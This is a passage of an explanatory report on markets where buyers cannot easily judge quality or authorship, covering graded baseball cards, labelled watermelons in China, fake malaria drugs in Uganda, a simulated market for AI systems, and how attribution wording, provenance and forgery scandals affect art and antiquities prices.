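*Dividing Online and Offline* (Jin and Kato 2006), a companion study, compared ungraded cards bought online with ungraded cards bought in shops, where buyers can inspect the corners with a magnifying glass. The shop cards were better by at least a quarter of a grade, a substantial difference when most ungraded cards fall between grades 7 and 8.5. The market had split three ways, with the poorest cards sold online without a grade, middling cards sold in shops, and the best cards sold online with a grade. About two-thirds of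 the online listings in the study were for graded cards. Companies had been grading cards since 1991, but demand for grading rose sharply once online markets appeared, and the average grade fell as sellers found it worthwhile to have lesser cards graded.

Adverse selection therefore occurred mainly among the cards that nobody had certified. A certificate of human authorship might divide the market for articles or pictures in a similar way, with certified work selling at a high price and everything else at a low one. The comparison is limited because a grader can see a card's flaws, whereas the way a writer produced an article may leave little trace in the text.

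### Stickers and lasers on Chinese watermelons

*Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2025) showed that a label can also change what sellers choose to supply, using watermelon markets in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang. Shoppers there can't tell a sweet watermelon from a bland one without cutting it open. Sellers partly can, from the sound of a knock, the skin and the curl of the vine. Bai gave 30 sellers ten melons each to sort into a better and a worse pile, and the better piles were sweeter than the unsorted fruit. When 150 shoppers tried, their better piles were no sweeter than a random selection.

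Shoppers said they would pay about 28% more for a premium melon, yet every stall sold one mixed pile at one price. 98% of households said that no local seller was consistently better than the others. Shoppers learn little about a seller from one sweet melon, since bad sellers have sweet melons too. Sellers therefore need a long time to earn a reputation for sweetness, and most didn't try.

In the summer of 2014, Bai recruited 60 watermelon sellers, each in a different market, who agreed to sell a premium pile and an ordinary pile for at least two weeks. In a third of the markets, her staff visited every morning and put a sticker reading "premium watermelon" on the melons the seller had chosen. In another third, they cut the same words into the rind with a laser. The rest got no label. Twice a week, her staff made unannounced visits to every stall and tested the sweetness of a melon from each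 pile, but sellers could choose which melons to label regardless of the results. Sellers paid nothing for either label, though shoppers didn't know that. The laser machine cost about $8,000. In an earlier survey of 300 shoppers, the laser label had raised the amount people would pay by 23%, and the sticker by a statistically insignificant 4.5%. Most said they trusted the laser more because it was expensive and hard for poor sellers to forge.

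The two labels led to different behaviour:

| | Sticker | Laser |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness of premium pile, compared with the market average | about the same | about 0.9 degrees higher |
| Sweetness of ordinary pile, compared with the market average | lower | about the same |
| Profit, compared with sellers without labels | no clear change | 30–40% higher |
| Sellers who said they searched for better melons at the wholesale market | 65% | 85% |

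People can taste a difference of half a degree on the sweetness meter. Some sellers with stickers put them on every melon except a few visibly bad ones, which they marked down. Their premium sales rose, but their ordinary sales fell by about as much. Sellers with the laser label charged a little more, sold more premium melons and lost few ordinary sales. Most sellers without labels went back to selling from a single pile as soon as the two weeks ended.

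Bai also offered half of the sellers in each group a weekly bonus, worth about a day's profit, if their premium melons passed both of that week's sweetness tests. The bonus improved quality in both labelled groups. When she withdrew it without warning, quality fell among the sticker sellers but not among the laser sellers.

Her explanation is that shoppers distrusted stickers from the start, after years of forged food certificates. From 573 households' records of what they bought and how they liked it, she estimated that shoppers initially gave a seller with laser labels a 24% chance of sorting melons well, and a seller with stickers a 4% chance. She assumed that a premium melon is sweet 62.5% of the time if the seller sorts well and 30% of the time otherwise. One sweet melon then raises the shopper's estimate to about 40% under the laser label, but leaves it below 10% under the sticker.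 An honest seller using stickers would therefore have to sell good melons at a loss for far longer before shoppers noticed.

The improvement didn't last. A year later, none of the 57 sellers Bai's team could trace was still separating melons by quality. The machine costs about as much as an average stall earns in twelve summers, so paying for it out of the extra profit alone would take much longer. Bai suspects that shoppers saw the laser mark as a supplier's brand and came to trust the brand rather than the seller. The company that invented the machine later sold laser-marked melons in several cities, which suggests that a large supplier can afford a signal that a small trader can't.

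### A trusted seller of malaria drugs in Uganda

People who buy malaria drugs may never find out whether the drugs were good, whereas watermelon buyers find out when they eat the fruit. In much of rural Africa, malaria drug buyers diagnose themselves, so when a fever persists they can't tell whether the pills were fake or the illness wasn't malaria.

Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, studied 99 Ugandan villages. In 49 of them, chosen at random, the charity Living Goods or its partner BRAC recruited a local woman to sell genuine drugs for 20–30% less than the local price. Nearly a year later, researchers posing as customers bought a dose from each drug shop that had the drugs in stock and tested the pills with a laser scanner. In the villages without the new seller, 37% of shops sold fakes. Ten people who inspected the packets and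 pills by eye did little better than chance at identifying the fakes, and price did not indicate which were fake either.

The newcomer's arrival cut the share of existing shops selling fakes by more than half, or 15 to 17 percentage points. About half of that drop could have come from shops that stopped selling the drug rather than improving it, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. The shops' prices fell by about 16%, to near the charity's price. Households were about a fifth less likely to think their nearest shop sold fakes, and sick children who received the drug got about 30% more pills.

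In this market the good product drove out the bad, the reverse of what Akerlof described. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues think this happened because villagers could now compare shops. If several people fall ill with the same fever and those who bought from the newcomer recover, the others have reason to doubt their own shop's drugs. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing Market Forces to Fight Fake Drugs*, the effect on quality was smaller in villages where many people held false beliefs about what causes malaria, and so had more trouble drawing that lesson. The theory also implies that an ordinary profit-seeking rival might have changed little, because villagers would learn nothing by comparing two shops that both sell fakes. The experiment didn't test that, and it can't separate the effect of the newcomer's honesty from that of its low price.

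An honest supplier of gardening articles could put similar pressure on its rivals over accuracy, because readers eventually see whether their pear trees survive. It would put much less pressure on them over authorship, because the state of the trees doesn't show who wrote the article.

### A simulated market for AI systems

The experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* varied how much buyers knew. Each of the 330 participants judged 30 cases, deciding whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each case they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the market, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

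Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a test score, which was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three. A third group, who faced nine lemons, saw the test score and the quality of the system's training data, which together identified the good system with certainty. The test score alone could be valuable. With six lemons, a system picked at random earns 13.5 coins on average, less than the 16.5 the researchers expected people to earn unaided. Avoiding the low scorers leaves four good systems and two lemons, which raises the average to 19.5.

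The test score helped people choose. Over ten cases, those who saw it earned about 36 more coins than those who saw only names when the market had three lemons, and about 24 more when it had six. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

But participants were poor judges of when to use the systems. When nine systems in ten were lemons, choosing one at random earned about 7 coins, yet people who had only names or scores to guide them handed over about a third of their cases. Those who could identify the good system with certainty used it only 58% of the time, and so earned about a fifth less than they could have. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. Buyers may therefore keep choosing lemons after well-informed buyers would have left the market, and may pass over good products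 even when they can identify them.

The experiment is much more informative about buyers than about markets. The price was fixed and the sellers were simulated, so good sellers couldn't leave and the market couldn't unravel. The labels were also always accurate, whereas the trouble on eBay and in Shijiazhuang was that sellers could make false claims.

### Reputation, guarantees, inspection and labels

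Reputation protected buyers only from what earlier customers had been able to notice. In Jin and Kato's eBay study, highly rated sellers were less likely to send fakes or nothing, but the genuine cards they sent were in no better condition than anyone else's. Buyers mostly rated sellers on whether the parcel arrived on time. A seller could also earn a good rating by buying cheap items, then use it to sell expensive ones. Two sellers Jin and Kato encountered had built up good ratings, taken money for cards they never sent, received more than 20 complaints and abandoned their accounts. Still, when an established dealer sold matched lots of old postcards under his own name and under new ones in *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under his own.

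Guarantees worked where someone could settle a dispute. At Genesove's auction, an arbitrator could cancel the sale of a car with undeclared brake failure or an undisclosed history as a taxi if the buyer complained within an hour. The arbitrator didn't consider faults in the steering or transmission. Two Chicago auctions were five miles apart, and prices were about 3% higher at the one whose arbitrator covered more kinds of defect. Ungraded baseball cards were hard to guarantee because sellers couldn't tell whether a returned card was the one they had sent. Disputes over who wrote an article are similarly hard to settle, because the writer usually holds the evidence.

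Inspection is worthwhile only if it costs less than it adds to the price. Grading a card cost $6 to $20 whatever the result, which made sense for a card that might be worth $1,200 but not for a worn one. Bidders at the car auction had about a minute and a half with each car, and Genesove asked why the auction house didn't inspect the cars itself. Sellers would have had to bring them in days early and might have lost retail customers in the meantime. Buyers and sellers could also have used the auction's certificate and then traded privately to avoid the auction's fee.

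Labels helped when dishonest sellers couldn't easily use them. A graded card comes in a sealed plastic case that is almost impossible to reopen without leaving traces, with a serial number that anyone can look up on the grader's website, so the grade can't be moved to a worse card. The laser label had no such check. It worked because shoppers assumed that a seller of poor melons wouldn't pay for it, and Bai points out that this would stop being true if somebody rented out the machine cheaply. Sellers of bland melons would then buy the mark too, and it would be worth no more than a sticker. Any website can paste a "made by a human" badge onto its pages, so that badge has the same weakness from the start.

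## How do art buyers price an uncertain attribution?

The wording an auction house uses to attribute an old painting indicates how sure the house is about who painted it. Different wordings bring different prices, so auction records show roughly how much doubt about authorship lowers the price.

According to Artnet News, an auction house that catalogues a picture as "by" Raphael stakes its reputation on Raphael having painted it. A buyer who can prove the house wrong can usually cancel the purchase within about five years, though the guarantee often doesn't apply if the catalogue mentioned that scholars disagree. The weaker the wording, the harder it is to get a refund, and "school of" has no legal meaning. Sotheby's once catalogued a pair of panels as "Hispano-Flemish School", although no such school existed.

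Economists estimate what each term is worth with hedonic regression, the method Genesove used on cars. Renneboog and Spaenjers (2011), in *Buying Beauty*, applied it to more than a million auction sales. Li, Ma and Renneboog (2021), in *In Art We Trust*, ran a similar regression on 1.1 million sales from 2007 to 2016, comparing works catalogued under the same artist's name and controlling for size, medium, subject, signature, date of sale and auction house. Because the regression uses the logarithm of price, the coefficient of −0.83 for "attributed to" multiplies the price by e^−0.83, or about 0.44.

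| Wording | What it promises | Price compared with a firm attribution | Chance of selling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to | The artist probably made it, at least in part | 56% lower | 10 lower |
| Studio of | Someone in the artist's workshop made it, possibly under supervision | 54% lower | 10 lower |
| Circle of | It dates from the artist's time and shows the artist's influence | 60% lower | 16 lower |
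| School of | A loose link, often only a country or region | 61% lower | 16 lower |
| In the style of, manner of | Someone imitated the artist, usually later | 73% lower | 14 lower |
| After | It is a copy of a work by the artist | 78% lower | 20 lower |

Most of the discount comes with the first step away from a firm attribution. If a painting accepted as a Rubens would sell for $100,000, a comparable one "attributed to" Rubens sells for about $44,000, and one with the weakest label, "after" Rubens, sells for about $22,000. The data show no clear price difference between "attributed to" and "studio of", which is strange, because the first means that the master probably painted the picture and the second means that somebody else did. *Investing in Art*, which covers six decades of sales, finds similar discounts of 50% to 80%, and finds doubt about authenticity in only about 3% of lots.

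These discounts reflect differences in quality as well as doubt about who made the work. A studio picture is often a weaker painting, and buyers would pay less for it even if they were certain that an assistant had painted it. The discounts also exclude unsold works, which are more common among pictures with doubtful attributions.

Graded catalogue wording helps explain why uncertain authorship hasn't destroyed the trade in old paintings. Catalogues separate secure attributions from less certain ones, so the owner of a well-documented Rubens doesn't have to accept the average price of everything that looks like a Rubens.

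### What a price implies about the odds

Suppose a sure original sells for $100,000, a studio copy sells for $10,000, and a picture that could be either sells for $40,000. A risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about the average outcome, will pay $40,000 if the chance *p* that it is the original satisfies

100,000*p* + 10,000(1 − *p*) = 40,000,

which gives *p* = 1/3. More generally, if *H* is the price of a sure original, *L* the price of a copy and *P* the price of the doubtful picture, the implied chance is (*P* − *L*)/(*H* − *L*).

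Real buyers usually want some compensation for the doubt, so the price implies a lower chance that the attribution is right than they believe. A buyer with $200,000 in total who cares about percentage changes in wealth rather than dollar changes would pay $40,000 only if the chance were at least about 38%. A buyer with $1 million would need only 34%, so dislike of risk matters less for rich collectors. Research costs also raise the chance a buyer needs, to about 39% for someone who expects to spend $5,000 on experts and paint analysis after the sale. The experts may still disagree, and the next buyer will discount the picture for the same doubt.

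Bidders may also infer from a hedged attribution that the auction house's specialists looked for better evidence and didn't find any, since the house would earn a larger commission from a firm one. That inference is weaker for cheap lots, because houses rarely spend much staff time researching them.

The discounts in the table suggest that the penalty for doubt could be large. If a sure original is worth 100, an "attributed to" picture sells for 44 and a later copy for 22. If the picture must be either an original or a later copy, a risk-neutral buyer would pay 44 only if the chance of an original were 28%. But "attributed to" means that the master probably painted the picture, and even odds would justify a price of 61. Part of the gap may be a penalty for doubt. The 608 auction houses and branches that Li and colleagues studied may also use the term with different degrees of care, or the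 master may have painted only part of many of these pictures.

Doubt can also attract bidders. In 2019 Sotheby's offered a small chalk drawing as "circle of Raphael" with an estimate of £6,000–8,000, and it sold for £62,500. If a genuine Raphael drawing like this would sell for £5 million, about a 1% chance that it was genuine would justify that price. A specialist at Sotheby's told Artnet News that such a label may prompt people to do research in the hope of proving that the artist drew the work.

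An auction price also depends on the most optimistic bidders. Monash University's *Real or fake?* quotes a specialist who called *Salvator Mundi* a good studio work "with a little Leonardo at best". The painting still sold for $450 million, because two bidders who disagreed were enough to drive up the price.

### Who chooses the wording

Attributing a work to a famous artist attracts bidders and pleases the seller, but a wrong attribution can lead to a refund. A cautious attribution can lead to a lawsuit from the seller. In 2006 Sotheby's sold *The Cardsharps* as the work of a follower of Caravaggio for £42,000. The seller sued after the painting was reattributed to Caravaggio himself, but in 2015 the High Court in London decided that Sotheby's had reached its view reasonably.

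English sellers once faced much less legal risk. A ruling from the 1790s treated the artist's name in a catalogue as an opinion, which left buyers to judge for themselves. A dealer who downgraded a Rubens to Rubens's workshop could lose the owner's business to a less scrupulous rival. In *Power v. Barham* (1836), however, a court held a dealer responsible for the artist's name on a picture's bill. Bicalho Ritzkat, in *Painted Lemons?*, uses English sales records from 1830 to 1840 to study what changed after the ruling. At the time, a full name such as "Peter Paul Rubens" was the strongest claim of authorship, an initial with the surname was weaker, and the surname alone was weaker still.

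After the ruling, the share of works with the strongest claim of authorship barely changed, from 10.2% to 9.9%. The share with the next strongest claim rose from 12.3% to 14.8%, and the share with no artist's name fell from 12.5% to 7.5%. Catalogues also began to carry notices that attributions were only opinions. Bicalho Ritzkat interprets the fall in anonymous lots as a sign that sellers were doing more research. But a surname alone was easy to add and committed the seller to little, so some sellers may have put one on pictures they would once have left anonymous.

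The ruling's effect on prices is unclear. Bicalho Ritzkat concludes that buyers paid extra for certainty after it, but neither the one-year nor the five-year estimate of the increase is statistically different from zero, and the one-year estimate rests on only 254 sales. The comparison group of anonymous works is also a problem, because sellers were changing which works they left anonymous. The evidence is clearer that buyers already valued a firm name, since before 1836 a fully named work sold for about five times as much as an anonymous one.

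France later wrote the vocabulary into law with the Marcus Decree of 1981, which followed a long dispute over a misattributed Poussin and requires sellers to use legally defined terms. *How to Deal with Misattributions in the Art Market* (Radermecker, Angelini and Marchenko, 2021) reports that researchers who studied the decree found no conclusive effect on prices. One reason may be that the decree borrowed its scale from Christie's and Sotheby's, and smaller houses had already been copying it.

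Radermecker and colleagues also built a model of when a seller gains by passing off a lesser work as the master's. The buyer sees the label and the price and can pay to check whether the label is true. Suppose a lesser work sells for $10,000 and is worth $15,000 to the buyer, and the seller asks $100,000 for a picture labelled as the master's. The model assumes the buyer estimates the chance that the label is false by dividing the lesser work's price by the asking price, which gives 10% here. A check would then save the buyer $85,000 one time in ten, so it is worth up to $8,500. If checking costs more than that, the buyer won't check and a false label can succeed.

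Even then, if a genuine work is worth $120,000 to the buyer, an unchecked picture will sell for at most about $110,500. An honest seller with a genuine work faces the same limit and therefore loses money when checking is expensive.

The weak part of the model is the buyer's estimate of fraud, which depends only on the two prices and not on how often sellers lie. A higher price therefore makes the buyer more confident. But in the model, once checking costs too much, everyone with a lesser work gains by mislabelling it, and a sensible buyer would expect this. The result about checking costs is more believable.

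### Painters known only by a nickname

Many Flemish painters of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries left no name in the records. When art historians recognise the same painter's work in several pictures, they may invent a name for the painter, such as the Master of the Plump-Cheeked Madonnas. *The Price of a Name*, by Oosterlinck and Radermecker, compares auction prices between 1955 and 2015 for works by these painters, by named Flemish painters and by fully anonymous ones. Works under invented names sold for more than those in either of the other groups, although Oosterlinck and Radermecker had expected their prices to fall in the middle.

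One likely reason is that art historians invent names only for painters whose work is good or at least distinctive, whereas a mediocre painter may be known by name simply because he signed his pictures. The named group also includes works by studios and followers, which lowers its average. So the comparison doesn't show that an invented name adds value to a particular picture.

Among the invented names, those coined by Max Friedländer, the leading expert on the period, brought higher prices than those coined by other scholars, and older names brought more than recent ones. Names that referred to a former collector brought less than names that referred to a place, perhaps because buyers learn nothing about the painter from a collector's name. Buyers seem to have valued a painter's recognisable style and a trusted scholar's judgement even when they did not know who the painter was.

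### What a paper trail adds

A catalogue may also list documents that support the attribution. Li and colleagues searched the catalogue entries of 1.8 million lots, by about 150,000 artists, for four kinds of information: who had owned the work, where it had been exhibited, which books discussed it, and whether it came with a certificate or an expert's statement. They call all four provenance, though strictly the term covers only the ownership history. About two-thirds of the lots sold, and half of those brought $3,400 or less, so the study covers many modest pictures as well as famous ones.

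| Information in the catalogue | Share of lots | Premium across all sales | Premium when it was new at a painting's second sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership history | 14.2% | 21% | 3%, not significant |
| Exhibitions | 3.7% | 42% | 11% |
| Literature | 4.0% | 54% | 16% |
| Certificates | 3.9% | 14% | 5% |

The premiums multiply, so the regression predicts that a work with all four kinds of information would sell for about three times as much as one with none. The first three also raise the chance of a sale by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

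These premiums don't prove that buyers are paying for trust. An auction house has more reason to research a picture it already expects to sell for a lot, so high prices could lead to good documentation instead of resulting from it. Li and colleagues tested this with about 6,600 paintings that sold twice. Paintings with twice the first price were only about 2 percentage points more likely to have new references to books in the catalogue for their second sale. The last column of the table gives the premium for new information that the first price did not predict.

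They also looked separately at estates, bequests and similar sales, where the owner probably wasn't waiting for a good moment to sell. The premiums there were about 18% for ownership history, 51% for exhibitions and 66% for literature, close to the main results or above them. But this comparison only addresses sellers' choice of timing. The premiums may still partly reflect quality, because a fine painting is more likely than a poor one to have been in a museum show.

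The paintings that sold twice are better evidence, because each painting is its own comparison. Their premiums are only about a third of the main estimates, or less. This suggests that much of the 54% premium for literature, for example, reflects the kind of painting that people write books about. The smaller premiums may still partly reflect fame, since a museum show between two sales makes a painting better known as well as better studied.

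The order of the premiums supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues reason that if buyers paid only for trust, ownership history and certificates would add the most and exhibitions the least, but ownership history and certificates add the least. Past ownership by a famous sportsperson adds 50%, while a record that someone bought the picture directly from the artist, which is much better evidence of who painted it, adds 14%. Some buyers probably just like owning something that belonged to a star, though the star may also have hired good advisers.

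An expert's catalogue offers a cleaner test, because it can change buyers' confidence without changing any painting. Pieter Brueghel the Younger often copied his father's compositions, and his workshop and followers made many more versions. In 2000 the art historian Klaus Ertz published a catalogue raisonné, a complete list of the works he accepted as Brueghel's. Victor Ginsburgh, Anne-Sophie Radermecker and Denni Tommasi studied sales from 1972 to 2017. According to Monash University, they found that buyers paid roughly 60% more for works accepted as Brueghel's own after the catalogue appeared. But Ertz had also organised a major travelling exhibition in the late 1990s, which may have made Brueghel more popular, so greater certainty may not explain the whole increase.

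### When Christie's asked for proof

In 2012, Christie's began requiring sellers to support their account of a work's ownership and country of origin with documents such as receipts, inheritance papers, insurance lists or old photographs. Li and colleagues treated this change as a natural experiment and used Sotheby's, a close rival with similar clients, as the comparison. They analyzed about 198,000 sales at the two houses using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

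From 2013, lots with any of the four kinds of information gained about 12.5% at Christie's relative to Sotheby's, and lots with certificates gained about 37%. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rule had changed in 2008, 2009, 2010 or 2011, they found no significant effects, so the gains don't seem to continue an earlier trend.

The 12.5% estimate is easier to believe than the 37% estimate for certificates, which has a plausible range of about 18% to 60%. The new rule was about ownership papers, yet lots with an ownership history gained only about 8%. Otherwise, certified lots at these two houses sold for about 7% less than uncertified ones. Li and colleagues suggest elsewhere that certificates matter less there because both houses refund buyers of forgeries. They could see whether a catalogue mentioned documents but not how good the documents were, so they can't say whether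 buyers were responding to better proof or to something else Christie's did after 2012.

### After a forgery comes to light

In May 2000 a collector paid $85,000 at Christie's Australia for *Faun and Parrot*, catalogued as a 1967 painting by Albert Tucker. It was a forgery, according to Simpsons' *McBride v Christie's Australia Pty Ltd*. The case is one of 54 forgery cases, involving 31 artists, that Li and colleagues found in press reports from 2007 to 2016. They compared prices for these artists' other works before and after the news broke, using artists without a scandal to account for general market changes.

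After a scandal, prices of undocumented works by the affected artists fell by about 23%, with a plausible range of 4% to 39%. Prices rose by about 55% for works whose catalogue entries included ownership history, exhibitions, literature or a certificate. These documented works normally sold for about 31% more than undocumented ones, but after a scandal they sold for about 2.7 times as much. They also became more likely to sell. Ownership history, exhibitions and literature all mattered more than before, while certificates made no detectable difference. A certificate is often one expert's opinion, and experts make mistakes. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Vermeer, authenticated Han van Meegeren's fakes.

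Greater trust in documented works can't explain most of the 55% rise in their prices. A scandal doesn't change whether a documented work, such as a Picasso exhibited in a museum, is genuine. If buyers were already 95% sure that it was, becoming completely sure would raise its price by only about 5%. For greater trust to explain the full rise, buyers would have had to give documented works less than a 65% chance of being genuine, and then lose all their doubts while forgeries were in the news.

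Li and colleagues suggest scarcity as another cause. Once buyers stop trusting undocumented pictures, they spend the same money on fewer works. The selection of works for sale may also have changed, if owners of good but undocumented pictures waited for the scandal to pass while owners of well-documented ones sold.

The timing is another reason for caution. Two forgers, Wolfgang Beltracchi and Pei-Shen Qian, account for 42 of the 54 cases, and 41 of those 42 came to light between October 2010 and December 2011. The artists they imitated include Picasso, Braque, Rothko and Pollock. If collectors came to want the best-documented works by artists like these more in the following years for unrelated reasons, the regression would show the increase as an effect of the forgeries. Li and colleagues got similar results when they compared the affected artists only with others born in the same decades,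 but that doesn't rule out a change in taste for the most famous artists.

Even so, the widening gap is hard to explain without some loss of trust in undocumented works. Buyers may also move to sellers they trust more. Li and colleagues cite *Discoveries of fakes* (Bocart and Oosterlinck, 2011) as showing that sales shift towards more reputable houses, such as Christie's and Sotheby's, when fakes are discovered.

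Much of the cost of a forgery falls on people who had nothing to do with it. About 86% of the lots in the study had no ownership history in the catalogue, often for innocent reasons. Collectors like privacy, auction houses rarely name sellers, and families lose receipts. After 2010, someone who had inherited a genuine Heinrich Campendonk without papers could expect to lose about a quarter of its value because Beltracchi had forged several Campendonks.

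## What did provenance rules do to the antiquities trade?

An heir with an undocumented Roman vase has a harder problem than one with an undocumented Campendonk painting. Even if every expert agrees that the vase is genuine, an auction house may refuse it because looters may have dug it up and smuggled it abroad. A vase taken from an Italian tomb in 1890 looks much like one taken from the next tomb in 1990, and only documents or old photographs can show which is which. A buyer may not learn that the seller had no right to the vase until a foreign government claims it decades later.

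Archaeologists also want to know where an object was found, which the art trade rarely records. They use the object's surroundings to work out what it was for and who used it, and looters destroy that evidence by digging. An ownership history usually starts later, with the first modern collector.

In December 2010, Christie's in New York sold a marble figurine for $16,882,500. It came from the Cyclades, Greek islands where people carved such figures in the Bronze Age. The head of antiquities at Christie's praised its "great provenance", which began with a collector in Lausanne before 1965. That met the trade's usual test, an ownership record from before 1970. But Greece has banned the export of antiquities since 1834, and Devlin (2023), in *Antiquity market trends in Cycladic figurines, 2000–19*, points out that none of the few lawful excavations before 1965 could have produced the figurine.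 Devlin considers it almost certainly looted and possibly fake.

According to Yates (2023), auction catalogues stress evidence that an object is authentic, such as its patina, but give little or no ownership history and almost never any archaeological context. They don't encourage buyers to ask where an object came from.

### How 1970 became the cut-off

The date comes from a UNESCO treaty of November 1970 against the illicit trade in cultural property. The treaty binds governments rather than collectors, and it doesn't apply to earlier exports. It requires the return of stolen objects only if they were listed in the inventory of a museum or monument, so this duty doesn't cover a pot that nobody knew about until a looter found it. The United States put parts of the treaty into law in 1983, and Britain joined in 2002. Later rules placed duties on importers and museums.

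| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Convention, 1970 | Governments that join | Require export certificates, stop museums acquiring illegally exported objects, and return objects stolen from inventories |
| US Cultural Property Implementation Act, 1983 | Importers of listed types of object from countries with a US agreement or emergency restriction | Show an export permit, or evidence that the object left before the restrictions began |
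| Guidelines of the Association of Art Museum Directors, 2008 | The association's member museums, most of them American | Normally acquire only objects that were outside their probable country of discovery before 1970 or left it legally afterwards |
| EU Regulation 2019/880, fully in force since June 2025 | Importers of archaeological objects over 250 years old that were found outside the EU | Obtain a licence by documenting lawful export |

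Most of these rules use a date other than 1970 as their test. American restrictions on Italian antiquities date from 2001, and Smarthistory's *Provenance and the Antiquities Market* says that Sotheby's then began asking sellers to show that an object had left its probable country of origin before 2001. The important date for Egyptian objects is 1983, when Egypt passed a law making the state the owner of antiquities found on its territory.

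By default, the EU regulation requires the importer to show that an object was lawfully exported from the country where it was found, whatever the year. If the object left that country before 24 April 1972, when the UNESCO treaty came into force, or if nobody can establish the country, the importer may instead document lawful export from the last country where it spent more than five years. Other cultural goods over 200 years old and worth at least €18,000 need only a signed statement from the importer. The regulation doesn't cover objects found inside the EU, such as a vase dug up in Italy.

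The 1970 test is mainly a museum rule. The Getty and the Metropolitan Museum of Art have adopted versions of it, and the 2008 guidelines let a museum make exceptions if it publishes the acquisitions. Museums adopted the test only after a series of prosecutions made undocumented objects risky to buy.

### The dealers and the curator

Smarthistory attributes the change in the trade to three cases. One was against Frederick Schultz, a New York dealer who sold antiquities that smugglers had brought out of Egypt disguised as cheap souvenirs. American courts held that Egypt's 1983 law made the objects state property, so dealing in them was dealing in stolen goods. Schultz was sentenced to 33 months in prison and fined $50,000. The UNESCO treaty hardly mattered to the result, because the courts relied on Egypt's ownership law and an ordinary American law against trading in stolen property.

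Giacomo Medici supplied major museums with classical antiquities from a warehouse in Geneva. Italian police raided it in 1995 and, according to Brodie (2014), seized 3,800 objects, 4,000 photographs and 35,000 sheets of paper. Some of the photographs were Polaroids of recently looted pieces, which investigators could match with objects in museums and auction catalogues. A court in Rome sentenced Medici to ten years in prison in 2004.

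Marion True, the antiquities curator at the Getty, had bought 42 pieces from Medici. Italy put her on trial in 2005 and eventually abandoned the case, but she lost her job. The Getty returned objects to Italy, including a statue of a goddess it had bought for $18 million.

The seized photographs gave investigators proof of what a seller knew, which buyers almost never have. They protected buyers only from the dealers whose files the police had found, and even then the protection was patchy. In *Mapping the Supply*, Tsirogiannis (2016) identified 12 pieces in six auctions in 2013 that had passed through Medici's circle, after earlier matches had been publicized.

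### What buyers paid for papers

Law may also affect the trade by influencing people who will never be prosecuted. Traders often say that customers avoid objects without a pre-1970 history because they worry about looting and expect a poor price on resale. In *Provenance and price*, Brodie (2014) calls this "autoregulation" and tests whether it happens.

The resale part of the argument holds even if buyers have no ethical concerns. Suppose a collector would pay $2,000 to own a vase for ten years and expects to sell it afterwards for $10,000. At 5% interest, that future sale is worth about $6,100 today, so the collector will pay about $8,100. If the collector then sees a 30% chance that the big auction houses will refuse the vase by that time, leaving a private sale at $3,000, the expected resale price falls to $7,900. The collector will now pay only about $6,850, a cut of 16%. The next buyer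 will make the same calculation, so the discount can grow even if no law changes.

Kiel and Tedesco (2011), in *Stealing History*, tested whether the Getty trial had such an effect. They used a hedonic regression on auction prices, with difference-in-differences, to see whether the gap between documented and undocumented antiquities changed after the trial began in December 2005. Documented pieces did sell for more after 2005, with other features held constant. The timing fits an effect of the trial, but Medici had been convicted a year earlier and museums were tightening their rules in the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the trial's effect. Auction houses may also have begun to research their best pieces more carefully, which would raise the apparent value of documents.

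*Market Responses to Court Rulings* (Beltrametti and Marrone, 2016) used 20 years of auction records and several court decisions. It found that both the share of antiquities with a legitimate ownership history and the premium for them rose after rulings that punished traffickers. This is a better test than one trial, because a single coincidence is less likely to explain responses to several rulings. The rise in both suggests that buyers wanted documents more, since a larger supply of documented objects should have lowered the premium, other things equal.

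They also found a fault in repeat-sales indices, a common way of measuring art prices. These indices track objects that sell twice and assume that buyers value each object's features the same way both times. Suppose documents add 20% to a vase's price at its first sale and 60% at its second. The price of a documented vase then rises by a third (1.6 ÷ 1.2) even if the rest of the market stays flat, and the index would show a boom. Buyers' tastes did change, so these indices are unreliable for antiquities in these years.

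Provenance appears to raise antiquity prices, but the size of the premium is less certain. Devlin cites earlier work in which any kind of paperwork added as much as 72% to an antiquity's price, well above the 21% that Li and colleagues found for ownership history in the wider art market. Another study he cites found prices a hundred times higher for objects with the best provenance. Paperwork alone probably doesn't explain that difference, because the best-documented pieces are often the finest ones, which early collectors bought first.

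Devlin's figures have the same problem. In New York, Cycladic figurines with an early or traceable history sold on average for more than three times as much as the rest, while in London the undocumented ones sold for more. These are simple averages, so a single expensive sale, such as the figurine that sold for £1,202,500 in London in 2016, can dominate them. Three of the four figurines that sold for over $1 million had a pre-1970 history, but all four were also intact, at least 25 cm tall and in good condition.

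If the difference between New York and London is real, the law could explain it. In New York, the time limit on an owner's claim against a good-faith buyer starts only when the owner demands the object back and the buyer refuses. In England, the original owner's claim generally expires six years after a good-faith purchase. Klerman and Shortland argue in *The Transformation of the Art Market* that American courts made buyers' ownership less secure in this way and, together with new norms and institutions, made provenance checks routine. Because many collectors hope to sell or exhibit in the United States, American law can affect prices elsewhere.

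### Fewer lots, for more than one reason

Early studies of auction catalogues generally found no provenance for more than 75% of classical antiquities. Elizabeth Gilgan studied Maya objects sold at Sotheby's in New York from 1971 to 1999 and found that none had a recorded find spot and only 44% listed even a general area of discovery.

The big auction houses have since changed what they sell. Smarthistory, drawing on Beltrametti and Marrone's data for Sotheby's and Christie's from 1995 to 2015, reports that the houses offered fewer lots, but with fuller histories, and that Egyptian pieces with a record from before 1983 have more than doubled since the Schultz case. In 2006, Sotheby's hired Jane Levine, a former FBI art-crime expert, to run its compliance division. Levine later wrote that buyers were demanding better provenance, and a colleague attributed the fall in the number of Mesoamerican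 lots to the firm's high standards.

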